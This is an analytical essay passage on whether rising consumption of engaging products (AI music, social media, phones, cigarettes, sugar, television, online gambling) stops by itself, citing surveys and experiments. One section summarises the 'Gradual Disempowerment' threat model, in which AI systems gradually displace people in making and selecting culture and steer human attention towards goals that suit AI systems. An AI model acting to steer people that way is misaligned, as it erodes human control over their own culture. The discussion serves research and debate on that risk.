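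Listeners are poor at filtering out AI music. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed a blind test that asked them to tell two AI songs from one human song. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users in the 2026 edition thought their playlists contained no fully AI-made music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% had at least one such track in their playlists. One track in a library of hundreds is weak evidence, but it suggests that people like some AI songs when they don't know AI made them.

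Many listeners are wary of music they know is AI-made. In the same survey, 43% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-made song without listening, according to Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music*. The share willing to try one out of curiosity fell five points in a year, to 61%, while the share who wanted to filter out such music fell from 45% to 41%.

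These figures are hard to reconcile with the boldest forecasts. CISAC, an international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, projected in 2024 that AI could account for around 20% of streaming revenue by 2028, according to Anadolu Agency's *AI-generated music floods streaming platforms. What comes next for artists?*. Genuine listening to AI music would have to grow more than fortyfold within two years to reach that share. For now the sceptic is right that listening has not kept up with the supply of AI music.

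### Who makes culture and who selects it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their economies, states and cultures without any sudden takeover, because AI would replace human participation bit by bit. Their argument about culture, which they define broadly enough to include beliefs and values as well as art and media, runs roughly as follows:

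1. Ideas, habits, songs and stories compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses.
2. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts. Those that helped their hosts often spread further, and those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it.
3. AI is the first technology that could replace people in every role in this process, including making culture, passing it on and choosing what survives.
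4. People will adopt it, because it is cheap, personal and endlessly patient, and because opting out becomes costly when everyone else uses it.
5. As AI systems take over these roles, what spreads will depend less on whether it is good for people. It will also change faster, which leaves less time to learn what is harmful.
6. People will then be less able to steer their culture, and harmful forms of it can go further than before.

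None of these premises involves hours of use. A person could spend as much time with media as their grandparents did and still live in a culture that people no longer shape.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, human culture may flourish as never before while becoming marginal. They compare this to the Indigenous cultures of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than in the past but little influence on the states around them. They think this outcome is not obviously bad in itself. In absolute disempowerment, people no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them, and superstimuli, far stronger than today's social media, direct their energy towards goals that suit AI systems.

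The second premise describes a limit much like the sceptic's. It is weak because a belief that destroys its community stops spreading only after it has done so. Kulveit and colleagues call it a guardrail against the most extreme cases and admit that it was far from perfect. AI would therefore remove a limit that was never very protective, though losing it could still allow much worse outcomes.

The argument depends most on the third premise. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the early example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers wrote about them, and the text went into the training data of later models, some of which adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. Culture passed through machines in this case, but its spread still depended on people, who shared the outbursts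 because they found Sydney fascinating.

A critical paper, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that gradual scenarios such as this one take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. The cultural argument depends less on such progress when it concerns making songs and pictures, which AI can already do, and much more when it concerns a culture in which AI systems are also the audience.

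### The same leisure with a different mix

Americans had 5.16 hours of leisure a day in the 2025 diaries. Suppose that AI systems select what people do in 20% of that time, through feeds and recommendations, and that people choose the rest themselves or with friends. Suppose also that the AI-selected part becomes 10% more appealing each year relative to everything else, as the apps did in the first example. The figures other than the 5.16 hours are invented for illustration.

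Satiation may slow the growth in AI-selected content's share of leisure. If satiation is weak, the content's appeal falls steadily as its share grows, and would halve by the time it filled all of a person's leisure. If satiation is strong, the appeal reaches zero when the content fills half of their leisure.

| Years from now | AI-selected hours, no satiation | With weak satiation | With strong satiation | Total leisure |
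|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.16 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.16 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.16 |
| 30 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 5.16 |

A survey of total leisure would show no change in any of these cases. With weak satiation, the AI-selected share still heads towards 100%, but a few years later. With strong satiation, it can never pass half, or 2.58 hours. The sceptic therefore has to show that people will tire of AI content so much that further improvements stop helping, not just that they will tire of it somewhat.

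That claim is the sceptic's best answer to the worry about disempowerment, and there is some evidence for it. Language models give similar answers to similar requests, few people kept opening Sora, and hardly anyone listens to most AI songs. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book by two people who work in the creative industries, describes a "slop ceiling", a level of quality below which audiences reject AI content. But better models can exceed that level, and listeners already fail to tell AI songs from human ones, so the sceptic's case rests mainly on the sameness of AI output.

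Even strong satiation would limit AI's role in making content more than its role in selecting it. A recommender system that detects boredom with AI songs can play human ones instead, so the AI-made share of listening could stay at 10% while the AI-selected share rose to 90%. Human musicians would still write most of the music, but software would determine which of them got heard, so they would have reason to write music that its algorithms favor. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar and point out that people who post on social media already adapt to the quirks of its algorithms.

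People can still control what software selects. Deezer's managers chose to exclude AI-made tracks from its recommendations, and the company plans to let listeners remove them from search results before the end of 2026. Both measures require a company to be willing to lose the listening those tracks would have brought, which is easier when they bring so little.

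## What consumers learn, and how fast

Deezer's managers removed AI songs from recommendations on their listeners' behalf. The sceptic expects people to make such cuts for themselves once a product has hurt them, or once they have seen it hurt others. Google's users learned something similar when they came to ignore poor ads. Cutting back on something enjoyable is harder, because a person has to get through four steps:

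1. Notice a cost. A late night causes a bad morning, but a neglected friendship can take years to fail.
2. Trace the cost to the product. A tired or lonely person has many possible explanations.
3. Decide to cut back, which is less attractive if friends keep using the product.
4. Carry out the decision, which takes self-control at the moment of temptation.

Failure at any one of these steps is enough to keep use where it was.

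### Noticing and tracing a cost

Researchers can measure how much a product harms people by paying them to stop using it. Before the 2018 U.S. midterm elections, economists paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. A much larger trial before the 2020 election had 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (Reason, 2025). More than a quarter of them stayed off for six weeks, while the comparison group stayed off for one. The extra five weeks improved people's emotional state by about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to the 52nd.

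Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the trial found little evidence of harm. The trial also shows how hard it would be for users to notice such harm, because they can observe only themselves, while the researchers had about 35,000 participants.

Suppose that someone spends some days with an app and some without it, and scores their mood every evening. The score varies from day to day by one standard deviation for other reasons, and staying off the app raises it by *d*. After *n* days of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*). For the true difference to be twice that error, the person needs

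*n* = 8 / *d*²

| Daily gain from staying off (*d*) | Days of each kind needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,200 | 17 and a half years |
| 0.09 | about 990 | Nearly five and a half years |
| 0.2 | 200 | 13 months |
| 0.5 | 32 | Two months |

This is a rough guide because it treats each day as independent and assumes that a person's mood varies from day to day as much as the trial scores varied between people. On these numbers, someone seriously harmed by an app could find out in a couple of months, while someone who suffers the average harm would probably never know. Small harms to millions of people add up, and the average combines people who lose nothing with people who lose a lot, though a sceptic can fairly say that a harm too small to notice in five years is not worth worrying about.

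Consumers have the most trouble tracing a harm to a product when the harm has no obvious connection to what the product is for. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of them mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also met more people in person. Some participants had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of using a chatbot.

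Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has little reason to blame it for their loneliness. The result needs replication because the effect is small and a fifth of the participants dropped out, more of them from the one-day group. The researchers found no significant change in general mood.

People also learn less about a product's past effects by quitting it than they might think. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) gives the example of a girl who has learned from social media to compare herself constantly with others. If she quits for three weeks, she may keep the habit and feel much the same. She could reasonably conclude that the app was harmless, although she might have been happier if she had never joined.

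### When leaving alone makes things worse

Some people understand exactly what a product does to them and are still better off using it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes products that people feel they must use because everyone else does, although they would rather those products did not exist. The evidence comes from experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, published as *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025).

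The researchers asked students what payment they would want for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on. They then asked the same question about a case in which they also paid the other participating students at the university to leave. Finally, they asked whether students would pay to have all participants, including themselves, leave, or would want money to accept it. They promised to carry out the mass deactivation at any university where two-thirds of the students signed up. The 2023 draft, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, gives these averages for users:

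| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment wanted for leaving when the others leave too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users who would be better off without the app | 64% | 48% |

The TikTok figures show why individual learning can't help. The average user is $28 worse off when everyone on campus uses TikTok than when everyone has left it. Quitting alone costs a further $59, which leaves the user $87 worse off than if everyone had left. A student who quits alone for a month will therefore correctly conclude that life is worse without TikTok. Better foresight or stronger willpower would not change the result.

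To check whether students answered this way because they dislike technology companies, the researchers asked people the same questions about map apps, and most of the value of those apps remained. Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. On average they gave it about a 45% chance for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less. The fear of missing out, which users gave as their main reason for staying, may also be exaggerated. If so, some people who quit alone would find leaving easier than they expected, and learning would help after all.

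Escaping a trap usually takes an agreement among friends or parents, or a school rule, so the limit comes from outside the individual. Even then the benefit may not last, because people who leave one app together can move to another together. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that banning TikTok for everyone raised the value of other social apps more than one person's leaving it did.

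Buyers can also dislike escalation and still pay for it. In a survey for the 2023 draft, 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every two years rather than every year.

### Failing to carry out a plan

Many users fail to follow plans that depend only on them. The best evidence comes from an experiment in *Digital Addiction* (2021). In the spring of 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

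The economists define digital addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app today increases the desire to use it later, and self-control problems, in which people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. They tested for each separately by randomly giving some participants a bonus and some a tool for setting time limits.

The bonus paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day below the comparison group's, and in the next three weeks it was 12 minutes below. The effect shrank by more than a third between the two periods, which suggests a habit that weakens with disuse rather than a lasting lesson, which would have kept use down. At that rate, the effect would have been under two minutes a day after another twelve weeks.

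Participants knew about the habit. They predicted almost exactly how much the bonus would reduce their use, and they correctly expected part of the reduction to last. But they mostly ignored the habit when deciding how much to use, unlike Becker and Murphy's addicts, who plan ahead. Participants had three weeks' notice of the bonus, and someone planning ahead would have started cutting back at once to make the paid weeks easier. They cut back by about five minutes a day in that time, and the economists estimate that their response was 12% of what full planning would produce.

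The limits tool let people set daily maximums for each app, starting the next day. About 89% set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, although the researchers did not pay them to. Strictly applied, those limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day. Actual use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes, or 16%, mainly because most participants could postpone a limit when they reached it. About 12 of those minutes moved to other apps, so total phone time fell by only about ten minutes.

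To estimate how much social media use comes from self-control problems, the economists added temptation to Becker and Murphy's model, which includes a stock of past use. Temptation makes people use the apps more than they had planned, and the extra use adds to the stock. In the model, removing temptation directly cuts use by 22 minutes a day. As the stock shrinks, use falls further and settles 48 minutes a day below where it began, a drop equal to 31% of the average participant's use.

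The experiment measured the 16%, while the 31% is a projection. If habits amplify the effect of the limits, the reduction should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. The economists think some participants lost motivation. They also assumed that the tool removed all temptation, a conservative assumption because people could override it. Participants were Facebook and Instagram users during a pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. People who found such a tool on their phones would probably have used it less.

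According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. For the second group, the added time was more than many people's total use.

People were fairly good at predicting how much they would use the apps. Participants with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, or 4%. But this error persisted in every survey, even though the researchers had just told them how much they had used the apps recently and paid them for accurate guesses.

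Even so, social media has value for its users. The brief estimates the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and the value of a single platform to its users at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. But estimates of that value are usually based on how much people would want to be paid to leave a platform while others stay, and Bursztyn and colleagues' results suggest that these estimates are too high.

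### What people say about their phones

Many people recognize that they overuse their phones. In a Pew Research Center survey of 9,750 American adults in May and June 2026, 53% said they spent too much time on their smartphones and 3% said too little (Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson, 2026, *About half of Americans say they spend too much time*). Among adults under 30, 70% said they spent too much time, and 62% said their phone hurt their sleep.

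Among the smartphone owners in that survey, 57% said they used their phone too much and 49% had tried to cut back in the past year, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 194* (2026). Of those who had tried, a quarter called themselves extremely or very successful, about half somewhat successful and the rest unsuccessful. So roughly one smartphone owner in eight had cut back in the past year and considered it a clear success.

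About 33% of all adults thought they used their phones too much and had tried to cut back. Another 12% had tried to cut back and did not think their current use was excessive, and some of them may have learned and then succeeded. But there is little sign that awareness alone is solving the problem. In the 2020 experiment, about 57% of participants also said they used their phones too much. The two samples differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it offers no evidence of progress over six years.

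Polls about phone use may measure guilt more than regret. People can say they spend too much time on their phones because it is the expected answer, as they might say they eat too much cake, without wishing they had done otherwise. In *About Half of U.S. Smartphone Owners Say They Spend Too Much Time*, the technology writer Nick Heer (2026) suspects that people readily shame themselves about their devices, though he also hears the same complaint from friends and family. He quotes the opposite view from a newsletter by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that people keep returning to Instagram for longer each year because they like it.

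People's choices about their own money are better evidence than either claim. In the 2020 experiment, participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits tool for three more weeks, and 24% said they valued the bonus partly as a way to make themselves use their phones less. Guilt can't easily explain why people would pay to restrict themselves. Still, $4.20 is much less than the $59 the average student wanted for leaving TikTok.

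Some people go further and delete apps. Human Progress reports that in a 2025 Deloitte survey of more than 4,000 British consumers, nearly a quarter had deleted a social media app in the past year, including nearly a third of Generation Z. Deleting an app is a deliberate choice, but people can reinstall it in a minute, and some may delete apps they had already stopped opening.

Reported changes in use can also exceed actual ones. Two weeks after the ChatGPT experiment ended, people who had given up AI for a fortnight reported much lower use than the comparison group. Among the 326 participants who shared their logs, the difference in logged use was not significant.

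### Is falling use a sign of learning?

The strongest evidence for the sceptic is that young people in many countries have cut their time on social platforms, according to the Financial Times and GWI figures. They had used these platforms most, so they had the best chance to discover the downsides. If they cut back because of what they learned, then the process Cowen described took about a decade.

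Other causes could produce the same fall. In RTÉ's *Why have so many people stopped posting on social media?*, the psychologist Constance de Saint Laurent suggests that people stopped posting private pictures when they realised that sharing them could have consequences. Platforms then filled feeds with advertisers and strangers, which made them less pleasant. She also mentions misinformation and people's feeling that they spend too much time online. Only the last of these reasons is clearly learning about overuse. She thinks use has reached a tipping point. This is plausible if a trap had been holding people in, because each person who leaves makes it easier for their friends to leave.

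The difference matters because people who left a worse product will return to a better one, while people who learned to limit themselves should resist it. Several kinds of evidence would help to tell these apart:

- Records of the same people over several years, showing that those who noticed a cost cut back more than equally heavy users who had not.
- Teenagers who have watched older siblings struggle and never reach the same level of use.
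- Use that stays low after a platform improves its feed.
- Freed time that goes to something other than another feed.

The 2020 election trial gave mixed results. Business Standard reports that people who left Facebook spent more time offline, while those who left Instagram moved to apps such as TikTok and YouTube. The North American figures also fit poorly with the learning explanation, because use there was still rising in 2024 although Americans have had these apps for as long as anyone.

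### Learning about a product that keeps changing

Even people who learn may learn too slowly. Suppose that better design adds 5 minutes a day to a person's excess use every year, which is about a dozen improvements of the size that Kuaishou reported from one change to its ranking. Suppose also that the person corrects a share *k* of the existing excess each year:

excess next year = (1 − *k*) × (excess this year) + 5

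Starting from no excess, the results are:

| Share corrected each year (*k*) | Excess after five years | Level at which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 minutes a day | Never settles |
| 10% | 20 | 50 |
| 20% | 17 | 25 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |

In this invented example, slow learning does set an upper limit on overuse, as the sceptic says. The limit is 5/*k* minutes a day, where *k* is the fraction of the excess a person corrects each year. Someone who corrects a tenth each year still ends up overusing the product by 50 minutes a day. If each improvement to the product instead increases the excess by a fixed percentage, the excess keeps growing unless learning outpaces that percentage.

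Researchers have trouble keeping up too. The economists who ran the 2020 experiment note that short video feeds have spread across platforms since they collected their data. The results of the 2020 election trial did not come out until April 2025. Cigarettes changed much more slowly, and smokers still took decades to learn about them.

Every step is harder when a product differs from one user to the next. Smokers of the same brand can compare symptoms, but users of the same video app see different videos, so one person's bad experience is weaker evidence of what a friend should expect. Learning from one's own past is also harder, because a feed that adjusts to its user may be quite different by the time that person has enough evidence to judge it. In the mood example, someone with a daily gain of 0.2 needed 13 months to gather that evidence, and the app would have to stay the same throughout.

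A personalised feed can also adapt when a user tries to cut back. If they begin skipping the videos that used to keep them up late, the system will show something else, and if they stay away, it can learn which notifications bring them back. This is an inference from how recommender systems work, and nobody seems to have measured how much this adaptation slows users' learning. A platform could use the same records to help people keep to their chosen limits, as the limits tool in the 2020 experiment did, but it would lose viewing time.

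People can get around some of these difficulties with general rules. Someone who decides never to have a video feed on their phone does not need to know what this month's version would show them, just as the reader who refused to buy *World of Warcraft* did not need to play it first. Such a rule works best for people who already know their weakness and whose friends do not use the app to make plans.

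## Whether past escalations stopped by themselves

Learning is slow, but people have had decades to learn about some older products. Cigarettes, sugar, television and comic books all caused alarm, and official statistics cover several of them for most of a century. For each, the questions are when use peaked and at what level, how long people had known about the harm by then, whether an internal or an external limit was mainly what stopped the rise, and whether use fell or moved to a substitute.

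Information is hard to classify as an internal or external limit. A smoker who quits after reading a government warning has learned, as the sceptic expects, because the warning does not force anyone to stop. But the smoker did not learn from experience. Somebody had to pay for the research and defend it against the manufacturers, so this kind of learning is an internal limit that depends on outside help.

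### Cigarettes

In 1900, American adults smoked an average of 54 manufactured cigarettes each. The figure peaked at 4,345 in 1963, according to *Consumption Data* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These averages include non-smokers. In 1965, 42.4% of adults smoked, according to *Tobacco Product Use Among Adults* by Arrazola, Husten and colleagues, which works out at about 27 cigarettes a day for each smoker. Smokers reach a limit because too much nicotine makes people feel ill, but more than a pack a day is far above any level that benefits them.

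Good evidence that smoking was harmful came about ten years before cigarette consumption peaked. *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (U.S. Surgeon General, 2014) describes the research linking smoking to lung cancer as abundant and coherent by the early 1950s. In a 1954 study of 180,000 older men, heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of non-smokers. Consumption per adult fell by 9% between 1952 and 1954 as smokers noticed the evidence, but by 1958 it was higher than before the scare.

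The industry worked to bring smokers back. In December 1953 the heads of the main tobacco companies met and agreed on a common strategy. They set up their own research body, published a statement of their commitment to public health, and spent the following decades disputing the evidence that smoking was harmful. They also promoted filtered cigarettes, which many smokers believed were safer. These efforts made it harder for smokers to trace the harm to cigarettes.

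In January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Cigarette sales dropped by as much as 25% in some parts of the country, according to American Heritage, but many of the smokers who quit in January and February relapsed in March. Consumption per adult fell by only 3.5% over the whole year and regained more than half of that loss within two years. Total sales set new records in 1965 and 1966.

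In a memo, the health economist Kenneth Warner (2004) associates the first four-year decline in American cigarette consumption with antismoking advertisements. From 1967, broadcasters had to air these for free because they also carried cigarette commercials. In the official series, consumption per adult fell by 7% between 1966 and 1970. Congress then banned cigarette commercials from the air, which also ended the broadcasters' duty to run antismoking advertisements, and consumption rose by 4% in three years. It fell every year from 1974 to 2000, but took until 1999, 36 years after its peak, to halve, and was still about 1,200 cigarettes per adult in 2012.

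Economists disagree about what drove the long decline in smoking. *The Economics of Tobacco Regulation* (DeCicca, Kenkel and Lovenheim, 2020) bases the case for information about health risks partly on timing. The share of adults who smoked fell between 1965 and 1990, while cigarette taxes were low and shrinking as a share of the price. The average state and federal tax rose steeply later, from $0.76 a pack in 2000 to $2.82 in 2020, and most smoking bans in restaurants and workplaces date from the same years. Smoking fell quickly then too, but it would have done so anyway, because most smokers at any moment started long ago and a drop in new smokers takes decades to show in the total. The make-up of the smoking population in 1995 predicted most of the decline to 2010. DeCicca and colleagues consider the best studies of taxes and bans less than definitive.

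A comparison with Europe also suggests that information about harm reduces smoking. In *Why Do Europeans Smoke More than Americans?*, Cutler and Glaeser (2009) found that Europeans smoked more despite higher cigarette prices and stricter rules. They attributed almost half the difference to Europeans being less likely to think cigarettes harmful. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a study of 71 countries, found that smoking worldwide was already declining before the global tobacco treaty of 2003 and that the decline did not significantly speed up afterwards.

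Warner, Sexton and colleagues (2014) make the opposite case in *Impact of tobacco control on adult per capita cigarette consumption*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of smoking since 1900 and projected it forward as if nobody had campaigned against it. On that projection, Americans in 2011 would have smoked nearly five times as much as they did. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as tobacco control. Warner and colleagues include the 1964 report and what followed, while DeCicca and colleagues would credit much of the same fall in smoking to smokers responding to evidence.

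The projection also gives a rough estimate of where smoking would have stopped rising on its own. Five times 1,200 is 6,000, so the ceiling would have been a little below 6,000 cigarettes per adult per year, about a third above the actual peak. Warner's memo, published as Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Tobacco*, likewise projects that consumption would have kept rising past 1975 and then levelled out. The projected curve can't be checked, but if it is even roughly right, cigarettes did have a natural limit, at a level that would have been catastrophic.

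Learning also varied by education. In the early 1960s American college graduates smoked about as much as people who had not finished high school. By the mid-1970s the graduates' smoking rate was nearly ten percentage points lower, Warner writes, because graduates had quit and the least educated had hardly changed. By 2004 fewer than 10% of graduates smoked, compared with over 30% of the least educated.

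Since 2017, the fall in smoking among American adults has been matched by a rise in e-cigarette use. Between 2017 and 2023, the number who smoke only cigarettes fell by 6.8 million and the number who use only e-cigarettes rose by 7.2 million, according to Arrazola and colleagues. The share using any tobacco product barely changed, from 19.3% to 19.5%. In 2024, cigarette smoking fell to a record low of 9.9% of adults, but 18.8% still used some tobacco product, according to the American Hospital Association's *Cigarette smoking rate drops to record low 9.9%*. E-cigarettes very probably do less damage, so the switch is a gain for health, but it is much weaker evidence that people want less nicotine.

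### Added sugar

The American supply of sugar, corn syrup and other caloric sweeteners peaked in 1999 at 153.6 pounds (70 kg) per person a year. By 2023 it had fallen by a fifth, to 123.5 pounds, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Corn sweeteners availability declined over the last two decades*. These figures measure what reaches shops and food manufacturers, so they include waste. If people throw away a third, they still eat about 100 grams a day, twice the World Health Organization's recommended maximum for someone on 2,000 kilocalories.

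In 1977 a US Senate committee told Americans to eat less sugar, but the total supply kept growing for another 22 years. The supply of refined sugar fell from 102.3 pounds a person in 1972 to 60 in 1986 as food companies replaced it with corn syrup, which made it look as though people were taking the advice.

The fall since 1999 is a better candidate for an internal limit, because the peak came well before any American city taxed sugary drinks. The fall was entirely in corn sweeteners, while the supply of other sweeteners rose slightly. USDA lists changing preferences among consumers and manufacturers as one cause, alongside rising corn prices and competition from refined sugar. In an earlier note, USDA mentioned greater attention to food, but also the growth of ethanol made from corn and more sugar imports from Mexico. Ethanol grew largely because of motor fuel laws, so part of the fall may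 come from an external limit that was not meant to protect health. The fall also seems to have stalled, since the figure was already 124.4 pounds in 2018.

The missing thirty pounds of sugar a year is about 150 kilocalories a day. As a rule of thumb, a change of 24 kilocalories a day eventually changes weight by a kilogram. By that rule, if people had stopped eating all of the missing sugar and replaced it with nothing, the average American would have ended up six kilograms lighter. Instead, Americans became heavier.

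### Body weight

Doctors call adults obese when their weight in kilograms, divided by the square of their height in metres, is 30 or more. For someone 1.75 metres tall that means about 92 kg. American surveyors have measured people's height and weight since 1960, and Fryar, Afful and Saif (2026), in *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults*, give the results for ages 20 to 74:

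| Survey | Obese | Severely obese |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1962 | 13.4% | 0.9% |
| 1976–1980 | 15.0% | 1.4% |
| 1988–1994 | 23.2% | 3.0% |
| 1999–2000 | 30.9% | 5.0% |
| 2017–2018 | 42.8% | 9.6% |
| 2021–2023 | 40.8% | 10.2% |

Well before the first of these surveys, life insurers knew that heavy people died younger. Since that survey, obesity has roughly tripled, and severe obesity, which starts at a BMI of 40, has risen about elevenfold. The weight plateau described earlier may well have stopped individuals from gaining without limit, but it did not stop obesity from becoming more common in the population.

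The two-point drop in obesity in the latest survey may be chance, since each estimate has a standard error of about two points and the difference between them has one of nearly three. Among people aged 40 to 59, the rate rose slightly. *Obesity and Severe Obesity Prevalence in Adults* (Emmerich, Fryar and colleagues, 2024) reports less obesity among people with a university degree, which again suggests that learning plays a part.

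More recent polls show a clearer fall in obesity, which coincides with the spread of new drugs. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) puts obesity at 39.9% in 2022 and 36.8% in 2026. From 2024 to 2026, the share of adults taking GLP-1 drugs for weight loss rose from 3% to 11%. These drugs, such as Wegovy and Zepbound, imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite after a meal. Gallup relies on self-reported height and weight, which tend to understate obesity, but presumably they did so in 2022 as well.

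The drugs could plausibly account for the whole fall in obesity, which amounts to 3.1% of adults. That would require a little over a quarter of current users to have dropped below the threshold. In the main trial of semaglutide, the active ingredient of Wegovy, patients lost about 15% of their weight on average, enough to take someone from a BMI of 35 to just under 30. An earlier Gallup report found that obesity had fallen most among people aged 40 to 64, who also used the drugs most. This is still a correlation, and other things changed in those years, including food prices.

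If the drugs did cause the fall, the limit was medical, not one that people reached by themselves. The drugs strengthen a signal the body already has, which supports the suspicion that modern food gets past that signal. Their effect also seems to last only as long as the treatment. Patients who stopped taking semaglutide after the trial regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year.

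### Television

American households had the television on for longer almost every year for six decades. The average reached 8 hours 55 minutes a day in the 2009–2010 season, according to Bunk's *When Did TV Watching Peak?*, which reproduces an Atlantic history of the peak. Most homes had been online for years by then, and viewing had grown more in the 2000s than in any earlier decade.

Household viewing hours depend partly on how many sets people own. In the 2008–2009 season, the average household watched 8 hours 21 minutes a day and the average person 4 hours 49 minutes. Nielsen attributed the continued rise in viewing to more sets, more channels and wider use of recorders. Time diaries, which count viewing only when it is the main activity, give a lower figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in diaries for 2013 to 2017, people watched for 2 hours 46 minutes a day on any device,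 which was 55% of their leisure time.

After the peak, younger viewers moved to other screens. Fortune (2015) reported Nielsen data comparing May 2015 with a year earlier for people aged 18 to 34. The television audience fell by 10%, to 8.4 million people in an average minute, while the audience for smartphones, tablets and devices attached to a television rose by more than 25%, to 8.5 million. These figures imply that television lost about 0.9 million people and the devices gained at least 1.7 million, nearly twice as many. Some of the gain is people using a phone while watching television, and people also use phones for messages and games.

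Television is probably the sceptic's best case among the large escalations. No law capped adults' viewing and the supply of programmes grew enormously, yet the diaries show almost the same daily total in 2025 as in 2003. Limited time stopped the growth, as the sceptic says it does, but only after television had taken more than half of people's leisure, and it did not protect them from the next screen. It is uncertain whether that much viewing is overshoot, since researchers never agreed on a harm from ordinary viewing as they did for smoking.

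### Online gambling

When governments legalize online gambling, they remove an external limit, so the result directly tests the internal ones. The harm was already known when the US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 to strike down the federal law that had kept sports betting out of most states. American psychiatrists had listed pathological gambling as a disorder since 1980.

Bettors' losses to American sportsbooks rose from about $0.4 billion in 2018 to $13.7 billion in 2024, according to the American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade body. Most of that growth came from new states opening markets, so it is weak evidence of how individuals behave. New Jersey, which opened its market in 2018, provides better evidence. Its regulator recorded about $11 billion in bets in both 2021 and 2022. That pause may reflect New York's decision to allow online betting in January 2022, rather than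 saturation, since many New Yorkers no longer had to travel to New Jersey to bet. By 2024 New Jersey's total was nearly $13 billion.

Between 2021 and 2024, New Jersey bettors' losses grew by about a third, while the amount they bet grew by about a sixth. Bookmakers had been promoting parlays, which combine several predictions into one bet, pay out only if all of them come true, and on average cost the bettor more. A cap on hours or on the amount bet would not prevent this kind of escalation.

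Britain has allowed licensed companies to offer and advertise online gambling since 2007, and customers' losses have not peaked. According to the Gambling Commission, customers lost £5.3 billion on online betting, casino games and bingo in the year to March 2019 and £7.8 billion in the year to March 2025. Losses grew despite the government's 2020 ban on gambling with credit cards. In 2025 the government also capped stakes on online slot machines at £5 a spin, or £2 for people under 25.

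Studies comparing American states that legalized sports betting at different times find financial costs beyond the lost bets. Scott Baker and his colleagues followed households' bank and card transactions. After a state legalized online sports betting, the number of bettors and the frequency of their bets kept rising, and people did not cut back on other gambling or ordinary spending to pay for it. They saved and invested less, and those already short of money ran up card debt and overdrew their accounts more often. Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio used credit records and found that bankruptcies rose by more than a quarter in the years after legalization. These comparisons separate the law's effects from national trends, though states that legalized early may differ from the rest in other ways.

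Gamblers do face one hard internal limit, running out of money. As with the extra egg in the plovers' nest, this limit takes effect through damage.

Norway removed slot machines from shops and public places in July 2007. Surveys afterwards found people gambling less often, with little sign that they had moved to other games. This was before smartphones were common, and gambling websites are harder to remove than slot machines.

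### Panics that came to little

All the cases so far involve something many people still regard as a problem, which biases the sample towards harm. A fair test also needs products that critics wrongly expected to ruin people.

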